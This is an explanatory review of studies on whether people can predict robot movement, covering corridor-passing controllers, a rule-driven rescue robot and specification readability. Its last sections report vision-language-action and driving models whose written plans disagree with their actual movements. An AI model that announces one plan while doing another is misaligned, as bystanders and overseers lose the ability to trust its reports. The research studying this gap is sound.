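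All five controllers use model predictive control, a method in which the robot repeatedly plans a few seconds ahead. Twenty times a second, the software generates 250 possible movements for the next three seconds, predicts where the person will be, and gives each movement a penalty based on collisions, obstacles and slow progress. The robot acts on the options with the lowest penalties. The controllers differ in a further term, which reduces the penalty for movements that show the robot's intent.

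**No legibility term.** The robot makes progress and avoids collisions, and nothing in its software rewards it for being understood.

With **destination-based legibility**, the robot tries to show which end of the corridor it is heading for. It uses the observer model from research on legible motion, with the two ends as the possible goals. Driving straight along the corridor shows this best, so the robot does not try to show how it will get past the person.

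The researchers placed imaginary goals to the left and right of the corridor's end and assigned the robot one at random. The robot steers toward that side early because its software gives the first step of each plan ten times as much weight as the last. It keeps to that side during the encounter even if the person is heading there too.

With an adaptive side, the robot has the same goals but chooses between them as it moves. It applies the observer model in reverse, using the person's movement so far to estimate which side she will take, and heads for the other.

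Social Momentum, a controller developed by Mavrogiannis and colleagues, uses the angular momentum of the robot and the person together rather than imaginary goals. This measures how strongly the pair is rotating around a point between them. For two walkers on parallel lines, it is proportional to the sideways distance between the lines multiplied by the speed at which the walkers are approaching each other. It is zero when they are heading straight for each other. Otherwise, its sign shows on which side they will pass, and its size shows how clear this is. The controller rewards movements that make the emerging passing side clearer. If the person drifts slightly to one side, the robot moves further to the opposite side, and the person can see that it has responded.

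The researchers calculated at every moment how close the robot and the participant would come if both kept their current speed and direction. They counted the conflict as resolved once the predicted distance between their centers reached 0.8 meters and stayed there until the two were closest. They also estimated the robot's share of the avoidance by comparing each change of course with what would have happened without it. Participants rated the robot's competence and their own discomfort on nine-point scales.

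| Controller | Settled before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoidance | Competence | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Fixed random side | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| No legibility term | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination-based | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 | 3.09 |

At the speeds in this experiment, 1.63 seconds corresponds to roughly 2.3 meters between the person and the robot, and 0.08 seconds to about 12 centimeters. With the destination-based controller, people were almost beside the robot before they had a comfortable gap. They complained that it "ignored my location" and "took the same path I was moving." They also sped up and slowed down more abruptly with this controller and the one without a legibility term than with the three that showed which side the robot would take.

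The destination-based controller did no better than the one without a legibility term, because everyone in the corridor already knew where the robot was going. They needed to know how it would pass them, and making its destination clearer did not help with that.

The column for the robot's share shows that the adjustment was mutual but unequal. Even with Social Momentum, the best controller in the experiment, people did about three quarters of the avoiding. The delivery robots in England also left most of the avoiding to people, but Social Momentum let people do it earlier.

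### A fixed side against an adaptive one

The results for the fixed side give some support to rules. A robot that picked a side at random and kept to it settled encounters almost a second earlier than one that showed no side, and about as early as the robot that adapted its side. The random side was often the less convenient one, so much of the benefit must have come from committing early and visibly, which a rule can require.

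But people rated the fixed side significantly less competent than either adaptive controller, more uncomfortable than the adaptive side, and more likely to bump into them. One participant said it "didn't adapt to my walking style," and another found it aimless. Its competence ratings were no better than those for showing no side at all. People seem to have wanted the robot's path to depend on them, as well as early notice of where it was going.

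Following the local convention, the other obvious rule for a corridor, doesn't help much if people can't tell until the last moment that the robot will do so. A convention clearly existed, since people and robots passed on the same side in 69% of encounters. With the fixed random side, the figure was 51%, as expected by chance. It was highest for the destination-based controller, at 81%, and the one without a legibility term, at 76%. The two controllers that most often ended up on the conventional side had the slowest coordination, and the destination-based one also had the worst ratings.

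Nobody tested a good rule about sides, so these results don't show that one would fail. People had no pattern to learn from the random robot, and in the two conditions that best matched the convention, the human chose the side while the robot showed no preference. If people knew that a robot would always move early to the conventional side, it might do as well as the adaptive controllers. It would at least commit early to a side that most people would leave free anyway.

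A rule of passing on the right would have trouble in cluttered places, though. *But Where Are You Going?!* (Fraune and Knepper) describes a shift that one of its researchers spent moving carts by hand in an Amazon warehouse. The researcher saw very little tendency to pass on the right. Workers passed wherever poles and pallets left room, and whoever had the lighter load gave way. A sidewalk with trees, café tables and garbage bins is probably more like the warehouse than like an empty corridor.

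### Participants did not report that the robot was clearer

Goyal and colleagues also asked participants directly about legibility. After each trial, participants rated the statement "I was quickly and accurately able to tell where the robot wants to go" on a seven-point scale. The ratings did not differ significantly between the five controllers.

The question's wording may partly explain the null result, because "where the robot wants to go" sounds like it refers to the destination, which was obvious throughout. People may also coordinate well without being able to say what they understood. Still, the experiment provides no direct evidence that anyone inferred the robot's intent sooner. The researchers calculated the settling times only afterward, in an exploratory analysis, because the questionnaire had shown no effect.

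The settling time is also an imperfect measure of whether the person understood the robot, because it depends on the predicted gap between them, which the robot can widen just by moving aside. Social Momentum made the widest and earliest swings to the side, so it would have done well on this measure even with a fairly oblivious walker. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that showing the robot's intent and getting out of the person's way are hard to separate here. The distinction may not matter much to a bystander, since both get her past the robot, but it matters for any claim that she could predict what the robot would do.

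### Walkers with something else on their minds

The second study tested whether the benefit holds when people are distracted. Another 45 people walked the same corridor while listening to a recorded passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. The robot used three of the controllers: Social Momentum, the adaptive side, and the one without a legibility term. The researchers compared these walkers with the undistracted walkers from the first study. The task demanded attention. Distracted walkers rated their mental effort at 8.6 on a 21-point scale, compared with 4.1 without the task, and they walked at 0.96 meters per second instead of 1.11.

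The controllers ranked in the same order as in the first study. Encounters were settled 2.35 seconds before the closest approach with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds with the adaptive-side controller, and 0.81 seconds with the controller that had no legibility term. All three times were longer than in the first study, but this doesn't mean that distraction improved coordination, because slower walkers take longer to cover the same distance. People also changed speed less abruptly around Social Momentum than around the robot without a legibility term. The difference was in the same direction for the adaptive-side controller but was not statistically significant.

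Distracted people, however, no longer rated the controllers differently. Their scores were more uniform, as if they were satisfied with any robot that didn't hit them. Goyal and colleagues suggest that distracted people may have noticed the robot's movement in their peripheral vision and reacted without thinking about it. If the researchers had used only questionnaires, they would have concluded that legible motion was useless to people on their phones.

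The researchers had predicted that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones, but the data did not support this. It seems to have helped both about equally. That is still more help than the lobby example suggested for someone looking at a phone, and the reason may be that a swing to one side is hard to miss in a narrow corridor. The distraction was also fairly mild, since 91% of participants answered every question correctly, and they all knew that a robot would come toward them on every trip.

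The robot's speed is the most serious limit on both studies. It moved at no more than 0.33 meters per second, less than a third of the participants' walking speed, while the Starship robots in Tallinn can go five times as fast. A slow robot gives people time to decide which side to pass on even when it gives no signal, and it is unlikely to frighten them. The participants came from a university, and many knew something about robots. They always met a single robot in an empty corridor and had several chances to get used to it. None was pushing a stroller, using a cane or walking with a friend. The researchers are now preparing a test in their own building, with ordinary traffic and crowds.

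### Workers who preferred a robot that doesn't adapt

People who share a workplace with robots don't always want the robots to adapt to them. Fraune and Knepper combined a focus group, a warehouse shift and three small studies of robots that move carts for Amazon. Above all, the workers wanted consistency. They asked for straight paths, a constant distance from walls, few jerky movements, and the same behavior whether or not a worker was in a hurry. When they acted out encounters, with some of them playing the robot, they suggested that it stay off-center in the aisle so everyone could tell which side to pass on.

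The same workers constantly adapted to one another, but most of them assumed a robot would be too simple to take them into account, so they were content to do the adjusting themselves as long as the robot was dependable. They asked for the right of way, and for robots that clear a tight passage before a person reaches it, only after the researchers suggested that robots might become smarter. They preferred consistency partly because they assumed the robots would be unintelligent. Fraune and Knepper also caution that people may dislike what they asked for, since nobody had yet tried the suggestions on a robot.

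Experience may explain the difference from the corridor. A warehouse worker can learn a robot's fixed habit once and rely on it for months, while an airport passenger can only judge the robot by how it responds. Consistency should therefore matter more to people who meet a robot often, and responsiveness to those who meet it once.

### The difficulty of checking a robot that adapts

Engineers also have reason to prefer fixed behavior because it is easier to verify. If a specification requires a robot to move half a meter to its right before it comes within three meters of an oncoming person, engineers can check that as they would a speed limit. An adaptive robot's movement depends on what the person does, which depends on what the robot has just done. To prove anything about such an encounter, engineers need a model of how people respond to the robot, and nobody has an exact one.

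The planner in the Michigan controllers ignores any reaction to the robot and predicts that a person will keep walking at the same speed in the same direction. The robot corrects itself by replanning 20 times a second, which worked well enough in the corridor. But a proof based on that prediction would hold only for people who never adjust to the robot, and under a theory of mutual adjustment no such people exist.

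Two parties who both adapt can also get stuck. If a person is walking down the middle of a corridor, a slight drift could change the robot's estimate of which side she will take, and its new course could make her change sides. The same thing happens when two people try to get past each other and keep stepping to the same side. The self-driving cars that started and stopped in time with other drivers had a similar problem. Goyal and colleagues cite a method for breaking such deadlocks in which the robot commits quickly and visibly to one side, which makes its behavior somewhat more like following a fixed rule.

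A robot's ability to recognize social situations would be even harder to check. "Do not drive through a queue" is a good rule, but to follow it, the robot needs a component that can distinguish a queue from three people who happen to be standing near a counter. Engineers would almost certainly have to train that component on examples, and they could prove little about the cases it gets wrong.

A robot that adapts to people can still follow a rule short enough to print on a sign: the robot takes the side you leave free. Bystanders can see everything the rule depends on, and can control where the robot goes by moving clearly to one side. That makes the rule easier to use than one about the width of the pavement. Engineers could test it by having people walk clearly to one side and counting how often the robot takes the other, although they couldn't prove that it always will.

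Fraune and Knepper note that when a robot's separate safety system triggers an emergency stop, it overrides whatever considerate movement the planner intended. In the warehouse, the robots sometimes detected floor reflections as obstacles and slowed down or stopped for no reason the workers could see. A robot that had begun to make way for someone could freeze partway, leaving that person to guess again whether it was waiting for her.

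## Whether people can foresee behavior from a robot's rules

A sign that states a robot's rule helps a bystander only if she can use the rule to predict the robot's next movement. Without a sign, she has to infer the rule from the robot's behavior. Researchers have tested both abilities, but most participants had sat down to study a robot or its rules rather than being on their way somewhere else.

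### Watching a robot with six drives

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, wanted to know what people make of a robot they meet without preparation. Their robot, R5, is a small tracked vehicle with a moving head. Its job is to search a space for humans, as a rescue robot might after a building collapse. It runs a program of priority-ordered plans with six "drives", each with a condition that releases it. A higher-ranked drive can interrupt a lower one. These are the drives, from the highest rank to the lowest:

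| Drive | What releases it | What R5 does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | R5 is near an obstacle and isn't checking for a human. The drive's priority starts very low and rises with time. | Shuts down for a fixed time to save its battery |
| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current, as on a steep slope | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | R5 is moving but its head isn't scanning | Scans ahead |
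| Detect Human | R5 has traveled far enough since it last found a human, is near an obstacle and senses heat | Moves about and shows colored lights, so that the person will move in front of its heat sensor |
| Emergency Avoid | Sensors at its corners detect something close | Backs up a little and turns toward the clearer side |
| Roam | R5 isn't asleep | Drives around, steering away from obstacles |

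None of the participants saw the rules' conditions, though most people could read these rules in a minute. In one experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 driving around a pen and interacting with a researcher. About half of them also saw a diagram with the names of the drives, which lit up as R5 acted on them. Nobody explained the diagram. In the other experiment, 55 adult visitors to a science center in Bristol sat beside the pen and watched for at least three minutes. The researchers showed the same diagram live on a large monitor for some periods and switched it off for others.

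Afterward, participants wrote in their own words what the robot's task was, why its lights flashed and what the person with it was doing. A researcher who didn't know which group each participant was in scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for accuracy. Participants also said whether they understood what the robot was trying to do.

| | Robot only | Robot and live display |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the account, video (0 to 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 |
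| Accuracy of the account, in person (0 to 6) | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's aim, video | 68% | 74% |
| Said they understood the robot's aim, in person | 50% | 89% |

People who saw only the robot earned less than a third of the points, even though simple rules controlled everything it did. Being in the same room as the robot didn't help. Yet two thirds of those who watched the plain video thought they understood the robot's aim. The people who confidently mispredicted the behavior of the four-legged robot Spot made a similar mistake.

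The scores measure how well people explained the robot's behavior, not how well they could predict it. A visitor who mistakenly believes that R5 is mapping the room will still correctly expect it to turn at a wall. Wrong explanations matter most for behavior that has no visible cause, such as R5's sleep.

### Why the robot went to sleep

Wortham and colleagues had asked the video viewers why the robot stopped every so often, by which they meant its sleep. Some viewers thought the question was about the short pauses in which R5 scanned its surroundings, and only one took it to be about the sleep, so the researchers left the answers out of the scores. For the science center they added a hint to the question, "when all its lights go out". Six of the 55 visitors then gave the right answer. (The paper gives the maximum score as 6 in both experiments. If this question counted in the second, as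 the paper also reports, the maximum there would be 8, and the visitors' accounts were even less accurate than they look.)

The engineers made R5 sleep to save its battery, and only beside an obstacle because a robot asleep in the middle of the floor could trip somebody. To see why visitors couldn't work this out, suppose that the priority of Sleep starts at 0 and gains one point per second, Roam has a fixed priority of 30, and the other four drives have priorities between 50 and 60. These numbers are invented, but the conditions are the ones R5 uses.

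| Seconds since R5 last woke | Where it is | Priority of Sleep | What R5 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Beside a bucket | 20, too low to displace Roam | Drives on |
| 35 | On open floor | 35, but there is no obstacle nearby | Drives on |
| 45 | By the wall, where a visitor is leaning over | 45, and Detect Human outranks it | Moves about and shows its lights |
| 65 | Beside the bucket again | 65, higher than everything else | Turns off its lights and stops |
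| 5 (after waking) | Still beside the bucket | 5 | Drives away |

R5 is beside the same bucket three times and does something different each time because a number inside its program has changed. Nothing that happens in the pen shows when that number passes 30 or 60. The visitor at the wall makes things more confusing. Someone who had noticed that R5 tends to stop near obstacles would expect it to stop there too, but another drive takes over and she sees colored lights instead.

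Watching for longer would not help much. Suppose R5 goes to sleep on one of every five approaches to an obstacle. A visitor who can see only the obstacle does best to predict that R5 will always drive on, which makes her right four times out of five but wrong every time it sleeps. A very patient visitor might notice that the stops come at fairly regular intervals, but a pedestrian who passes a robot once could not. Even if she knew the rule, she would need to know when the robot last slept.

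People guessed at explanations for R5's behavior from the objects they could see in its pen. One participant thought R5 was making a 3D map and might then throw something into the bucket. Another thought it was aiming for a black spot in a picture, and a third suggested that it was looking for certain colors. All of them had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They attributed more elaborate purposes to the robot than it had.

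None of this makes R5 harder to verify, since an engineer with access to the timer could check that the robot never sleeps on open floor. Wortham and colleagues distinguish helping observers form a useful mental model of a robot from verifying its behavior, and their results show how much the two can differ.

### Showing or speaking the active drive

The live display nearly doubled the accuracy of people's accounts in both experiments. This was partly because R5 runs on rules. Its engineers had already named the parts of its program, and the program reports each part as it runs, so the display needed little more than a wireless link and a diagram. To build a similar display for a learned policy, an engineer would first have to find or create parts that are meaningful enough to name.

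But participants who saw the display had an advantage similar to that of the people who read "TURNING LEFT" on Spot. One question was what the robot's task was, and one label on the monitor was "Detect Human". The display may have taught people how R5 works or given them the words for a correct answer, and the scores for their accounts can't show which.

The display also showed which drive was active, but not the conditions for switching to another. A visitor who saw "Roam" light up still couldn't tell that Sleep was about to take over. In this respect the display worked like an intent signal, and visitors' results with it are weak evidence about whether people could have used the rules themselves. Even with the display, the average account earned less than 60% of the points.

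Few bystanders will have a monitor beside them, so Wortham and Rogers (2017), in *The Muttering Robot*, had the robot say its selected behavior aloud. This significantly improved people's understanding, by about as much as the live display had. It had no significant effect on how people felt about the robot, though they may have liked it slightly more. Speech would reach more people in a hospital corridor than a diagram would, but it has the same limit, because the robot announced only its current behavior and not what would make that behavior change.

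### Reading a robot's rules as formulas

If people can't infer a robot's rules from watching it, a deployer could show them the rules. Many engineers consider a specification in temporal logic suitable for this because every number in it has a definite meaning, unlike the millions of numbers in a neural network. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched the literature from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 papers claiming that humans can understand such specifications. None had tested the claim on people other than its authors.

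Siu, Leahy and Mann tested 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which a blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red agents. For each case, participants saw the starting positions and a specification in signal temporal logic that limited what the blue team could do. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game, some plan that satisfied it could lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

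An invented specification for a single blue robot shows why this is difficult:

F[0,10] (robot is at the flag) ∧ G[0,10] (distance to nearest red agent > 1)

The symbol ∧ means "and". The robot must reach the flag at some point in the first ten steps, and it must stay more than one square away from the red agents throughout those steps. The formula doesn't require the robot to go home or to avoid the red agents after the tenth step, although most readers will picture a robot that fetches the flag safely and carries it home. A robot that picks up the flag and drives into a red agent after the tenth step satisfies the formula but loses, so the correct answer is that the specification allows a loss.

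Participants answered 45% of the cases correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking one of the three answers at random would have scored about 33%. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, meaning that every permitted plan would win, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%.

More often than not, participants judged valid specifications correctly but misjudged those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan, without considering all the other plans the specification permitted.

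Unfamiliar symbols don't seem to be the main problem. People saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees, which many researchers consider inherently easy to understand. They preferred the English text, but neither it nor the trees made a significant difference to their accuracy. Longer and more deeply nested specifications weren't significantly harder either, perhaps because all the specifications tested were fairly short.

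Participants who were familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were very confident overall, and about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The other participants were only slightly more confident when they were right. A company that published its robot's specification might therefore leave readers, including experts, too sure of what the robot will do.

### Practice at checking a specification

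Training might improve on this. In *STL*, a follow-up with the same main title, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) had 55 adults judge ten specifications each for a similar game. The robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. This time the only answers were valid and invalid, so guessing would be right half the time.

A control group answered without drawing anything. Two other groups first had to support their answer by drawing paths for the robot. Participants had to draw three paths that satisfied the specification and won before answering "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, software rejected any path that broke the specification.

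| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. All three groups did better than chance, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent. These figures exclude eight people who more or less gave up. As in the earlier study, people's confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right. The bias toward answering "valid" didn't clearly reappear. The rise from 45% in the earlier study to 65% isn't evidence of progress, because the second study offered one fewer wrong answer.

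Without feedback, a third of the paths participants drew broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. But when a specification allowed a loss, participants who mistakenly called it valid were more likely than the others to have drawn paths that satisfied it. They had understood what the robot was allowed to do but missed the permitted path that ended badly. One participant described a better method for finding such paths: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged."

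Few pedestrians will try to check a delivery robot's specification, and mostly they don't need to. A bystander needs to foresee only what the robot will do in the next few seconds in her situation, whereas checking a specification means foreseeing everything the robot might do under it, which Hurley and colleagues acknowledge is especially demanding. People also do better when they judge one concrete case. Siu and colleagues reanalyzed data from an earlier study in which students and researchers trained in temporal logic decided whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. These participants were right more often than the capture-the-flag players, though some still had trouble recognizing sequences that broke the formula.

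These results count against the idea that making a rule exact makes it understandable, but they don't show that people would misunderstand a sign reading "This robot stops when you are within two meters." They also suggest a problem with constraints, which usually leave a robot several permitted movements. A reader may imagine only one of them, as the capture-the-flag players seem to have done.

### Scripts that people can pick up by watching

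Other rules are much easier to learn by watching. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote ten scripts for *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, each a small state machine that moves an agent around a grid with walls and colored blocks. Some scripts are routines, such as moving up until the agent hits a wall and then down until it hits another. Others have a goal, such as finding a green block and carrying it toward an empty corner. After seeing some example runs, participants watched an agent for 20 steps and then predicted its next five actions. At each step the agent could move in one of four directions, stay where it was or interact with a block.

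The researchers mainly wanted to test their own prediction method, ROTE, in which a language model writes short computer programs that might explain the agent's movements and the programs that fit best get more weight. ROTE predicted about 52% of the actions correctly, compared with 17% for random guessing among six actions, and people did not do significantly better than ROTE. So 20 steps were enough for people to learn a good deal about a script they had never read, though they still got many actions wrong.

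People tended to do better than ROTE on scripts with a goal, and ROTE tended to do better on repetitive routines, although Jha and colleagues caution that this doesn't explain all the differences. People and ROTE also did well on different scripts in a related test, in which ten people acted out the scripts from descriptions and 25 others predicted what these players would do. The human predictors were much better than ROTE when a player patrolled clockwise or moved pink blocks to a corner. ROTE was better when a player went up and down or moved in an L shape.

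People misread R5 because they looked for a goal involving the bucket or the picture, when the robot had acted only because a timer had run out. In other cases, people can predict behavior from a goal without learning any rule. Someone who sees an agent pick up a green block and head for a corner can infer the goal and then expect an efficient path to it. Advocates of intent-showing motion would therefore expect people to be good at foreseeing what a robot will do.

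Observers could also see most of the information the scripts used. An agent on the up-and-down patrol may be going either way when it is in the middle of the grid, but its last step shows which. An agent on the L-shaped patrol goes down, then right, and returns to where it started, so an observer has to remember the starting point. Another agent patrols the four corners but tries to avoid touching colored blocks. It keeps leaving the edge of the grid, and the reason isn't obvious until the observer notices that a block is in the way each time.

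An observer who watches twenty steps sees more of some routines than others. The grid measures 10 squares by 10, so a sweep from top to bottom takes at most nine moves, and she will see at least one complete sweep. A lap around the edge takes about 30 moves, so she sees only part of one and has to guess that the robot will keep turning at the corners. A snake-like path through every row takes even longer. R5's sleep depends on a timer that she can't detect from the robot's recent movements, however many of them she watches.

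A bystander can learn a robot's rule by watching if she can see what the rule depends on, or infer it from what the robot has just done. This seems to be a better test of a rule than whether it is short. She could learn that a robot waits at every curb, but not that it waits on a clear sidewalk when its connection to an operator drops, even though that rule is also simple.

Bystanders may not need to learn some rules. Jha and colleagues cite cognitive science research suggesting that people often see others as following a script, without considering their beliefs and goals. For example, when someone steps into a crosswalk, a driver doesn't need to know where that person is ultimately going. A robot that waits for the green light and then crosses is following a script that everyone on the street already knows. This is a reason to give robots rules that copy familiar conventions rather than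 rules that engineers invent to suit the robot's design.

However, conditions on the grid were about as favorable to prediction as they could be. Participants saw the whole scene from above, nothing else was moving, and prediction was their only task. The agents also always had the exact positions of the walls and blocks. A sidewalk robot can mistake a reflection for an obstacle, and then even someone who has learned its rule perfectly will mispredict what it does.

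### What a fair comparison would need

Supporters of rules also need to show that rule-based control makes a robot more predictable than the alternatives, and these experiments don't do that. Wortham and colleagues tested one rule-driven robot with and without a display. Participants in the grid study predicted the behavior of scripted agents and human players. That study also trained a neural network to imitate the agents, but it compared the network's predictions with people's and didn't ask anyone to predict the behavior of an agent controlled by the network. The decision trees in the capture-the-flag study were another way of writing the same rules, so that study didn't compare rules with a learned policy either.

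None of the participants were real bystanders. The science center visitors came closest, but they had agreed to sit down and watch.

It isn't obvious whether bystanders would find a learned policy or a state machine easier to predict. A policy trained on recordings of people steering a robot might move in ways that passersby find familiar, while a state machine might switch abruptly between modes for reasons they can't see. But a learned policy might also respond differently to two situations that look the same to bystanders, for reasons that nobody could explain on a posted sign.

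To settle the question, researchers could place one robot in one busy building and alternate between two controllers, one that follows a short list of written rules and one trained on recordings of people steering the robot through the same building. The controllers would have to match in speed, in how much room they leave people and in how often they stop. Otherwise the robot might be easier to predict under one controller just because it moved more cautiously.

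On some days a sign at the entrance would describe the robot in three sentences, and on other days there would be none. The sign for the rule-driven robot would state its rules, and the sign for the other robot would be the same length and summarize what that robot usually does.

Assistants would ask people who had just come within sight of the robot what it would do in the next five seconds. The possible answers should be coarse, such as passing on the left, passing on the right, stopping or continuing to wait. Parekh, Bramblett and colleagues (2024), in *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave*, argue that people predict robot behavior in similarly coarse terms, expecting an autonomous car to merge or stay in its lane without working out its exact steering angle. In an initial user study, a model built on this idea matched people's predictions better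 than existing methods did.

People would also say how sure they were, as a percentage. A common scoring method converts this confidence to a fraction, subtracts 1 if the prediction was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. Someone who is 90% sure and wrong gets 0.81, while someone who is 50% sure and wrong gets 0.25, so higher scores are worse and confident mistakes, which turn up in several of these studies, are penalized most. Because asking people questions draws their attention to the robot, cameras should also record people who were not questioned, to measure how early they change course and how often they have to stop suddenly.

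If rule-based control alone makes robots predictable, people should predict the rule-driven robot better even without a sign. If rules help only those who know them, people should predict that robot better only on days with a sign. If the sign helps just as much with the learned policy, then people needed a good description, whether or not the robot followed rules.

The researchers should then move to another building, where a different model of robot follows the same rules, and question people who had seen the sign in the first building. This would directly test the supporters' claim that a rule learned from one robot carries over to others.

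The experiment would need about 350 people in each condition, each giving one answer, to reliably detect a rise from 60% to 70% in correct predictions. Testing whether the sign helps more with one robot than with the other would take about twice as many per condition, or roughly 2,800 people across the four conditions. Thousands of people walked past the white box with the peephole, so a busy campus or hospital could supply enough participants even if most of those asked refused to stop.

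## Whether learned policies do what they announce

Until somebody runs that comparison, the case for rules depends partly on how well people could predict what a robot with a learned policy will do. Whoever deploys such a robot has no list of conditions to publish, but many vision-language-action models now generate a short plan in words before the robot moves. If the robot displayed or spoke that plan, a passerby could know its next step without knowing any rules.

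*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes a model that divides a task such as sorting clothes by color into small written steps and then turns each step into movement. The model's engineers write that they can read these steps to see what the robot intends to do and "predict its next steps".

Bystanders usually can't read a robot's written reasoning. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) notes that explicit communication with vision-language-action models goes only from the person to the robot, and suggests that written reasoning could help people interpret what the robot does. For *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), researchers simulated an operator who meets a robot in a warehouse corridor and asks about its plan. When the robot gave the most informative steps first, participants' guesses were right 85% of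 the time after hearing a fifth of the plan, or about two actions.

In that study, the words described the robot's actual plan. A vision-language-action model generates words and movements as different outputs, and they can disagree.

### A plan for one hand and a reach with the other

A robot's words and movements should be most likely to agree in G0.5, a model for two-armed robots. Many other models use one component to interpret the scene and another to produce the movement. *G0.5* (2026), the paper that introduced the model in August, describes a single network that generates both the words and the movements. It first generates a plan, such as reaching for a door handle with the right gripper, then a code that selects an arm, then codes for that arm's movement. Galaxea, the company that built the model, argues that the reasoning therefore feeds directly into the action and that prompts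 "directly steer" behavior, but its own tests of how wording changes movement were small and qualitative.

Palnitkar and Kurdydyk (2026), in *Says Left, Reaches Right*, tested whether a robot's written plan controls its arm. They used the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates from a network's internal activity which words it is about to write. It also lets researchers edit that activity, for example by swapping the representations of "left" and "right". If the words and the movement depend on the same representations, the edit should change both.

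One study took single moments from 120 recorded robot tasks and kept the 75 in which the instruction named one hand and the model selected one arm. An arm counted as reaching if any of its joints turned by more than 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees). Without any edits, the model reached in 35 of the 75 cases, always with the hand named in the instruction. Its plan mentioned a side in 51 cases.

| What the researchers changed | Plans that switched sides (of 51) | Reaches that switched arms (of 35) |
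|---|---|---|
| Internal representations of "left" and "right" | 45 | 0 |
| The side named in the instruction | 30 | 10 |
| The words of the plan, by force | – | 2 |
| The words and the arm code, by force | – | 3 |
| The same, plus memory from an instruction naming the other hand | – | 21 |

The internal edit switched 88% of the plans but redirected no reaches. Editing did affect the arm's movement, because this edit stopped 11 of the 35 reaches and a stronger one stopped 18. The unedited plan had mentioned a side in 21 of the 35 reaches, and the edit switched that side in 17. In 8 of these 17, the edited plan mentioned one hand and the model reached with the other. In the remaining 9, neither arm reached.

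The last row of the table helps explain this. Some of G0.5's layers use attention, which draws on individual earlier words, while others keep a recurrent memory, a running summary of everything so far. Palnitkar and Kurdydyk found that the plan's words depend mainly on attention and the movement codes mainly on the recurrent memory. When they forced the plan and arm code and also copied in the memory from an instruction that named the other hand, 21 reaches switched. Removing the original memory caused part of this effect, since memory from a neutral instruction, with "free" or "bare" in place of the side, switched 10 or 12.

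The split between words and movements doesn't seem to come from the network's architecture alone. In 96% of prompts on a text task, a language model with the same architecture but no robot training followed a plan that was forced on it. But G0.5 could not do that task at all, so the comparison doesn't show whether robot training caused the split.

### What the edits mean for someone reading the plan

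The edits show that G0.5's plan has little control over its arm, but the plan could still help predict what the arm will do, just as a barometer helps forecast rain without causing it. Palnitkar and Kurdydyk acknowledge that they tested control and not prediction. A bystander needs only prediction, and in the unedited runs anyone who knew the instruction would have named the correct arm every time.

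The plan may predict the movement well only because both follow from the instruction, so it could fail when the instruction affects them differently. In a further check on 221 public recordings, the researchers found some cases of this without any internal editing. They ran the first frame of each recording twice, once with its original instruction and once with the other hand named. The plan mentioned a side in 164 runs, and the arm code disagreed with it in 15 of them, all with the changed instruction. A displayed plan might therefore be accurate in routine work but wrong in unusual situations, when bystanders would need it most.

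The evidence is narrow, though. It covers one frozen model, and the main result rests on 35 reaches. The researchers calculated the movements from the model's codes rather than running them on a robot. In the check on public recordings, they compared only the plan and the arm code and did not measure a reach.

### Cars that plan to yield and don't brake

Researchers have found similar disagreements in unedited driving models. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its path. Written reasoning can be functional without being faithful. A reviewer compared 200 outputs of Alpamayo, an open-source driving model, before and after a round of training, and found that the planned paths had often improved even where the written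 reasoning had not.

Foutter and colleagues then trained their own planner, which writes a description of the scene, a justification and a maneuver such as "yield" before it outputs a path. They checked five links in this chain, including whether the description fit the camera image and whether the path carried out the maneuver. To improve the links, they built a critic called Pinocchio, a second model that judges whether two steps are consistent, and rewarded the planner when it approved. These are the results on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany:

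| Training | All five links consistent | Path matches the stated maneuver |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 27.7% | 60.1% |
| Plus a reward for accurate paths | 43.4% | 73.6% |
| Plus rewards for accurate paths and consistency | 61.4% | 82.5% |

The right-hand column matters most to a pedestrian. If the car displayed its maneuver, the display would be wrong about four times in ten after basic training and more than one time in six after training for consistency. Training for consistency made the error in the planned path only about 4% larger than training with the reward for accuracy alone. One reason for caution is that Google's Gemini model both labeled the examples used to train the critic and graded the final results. Its judgments matched the majority view of human reviewers on 87% to 95% of a sample, depending on the link.

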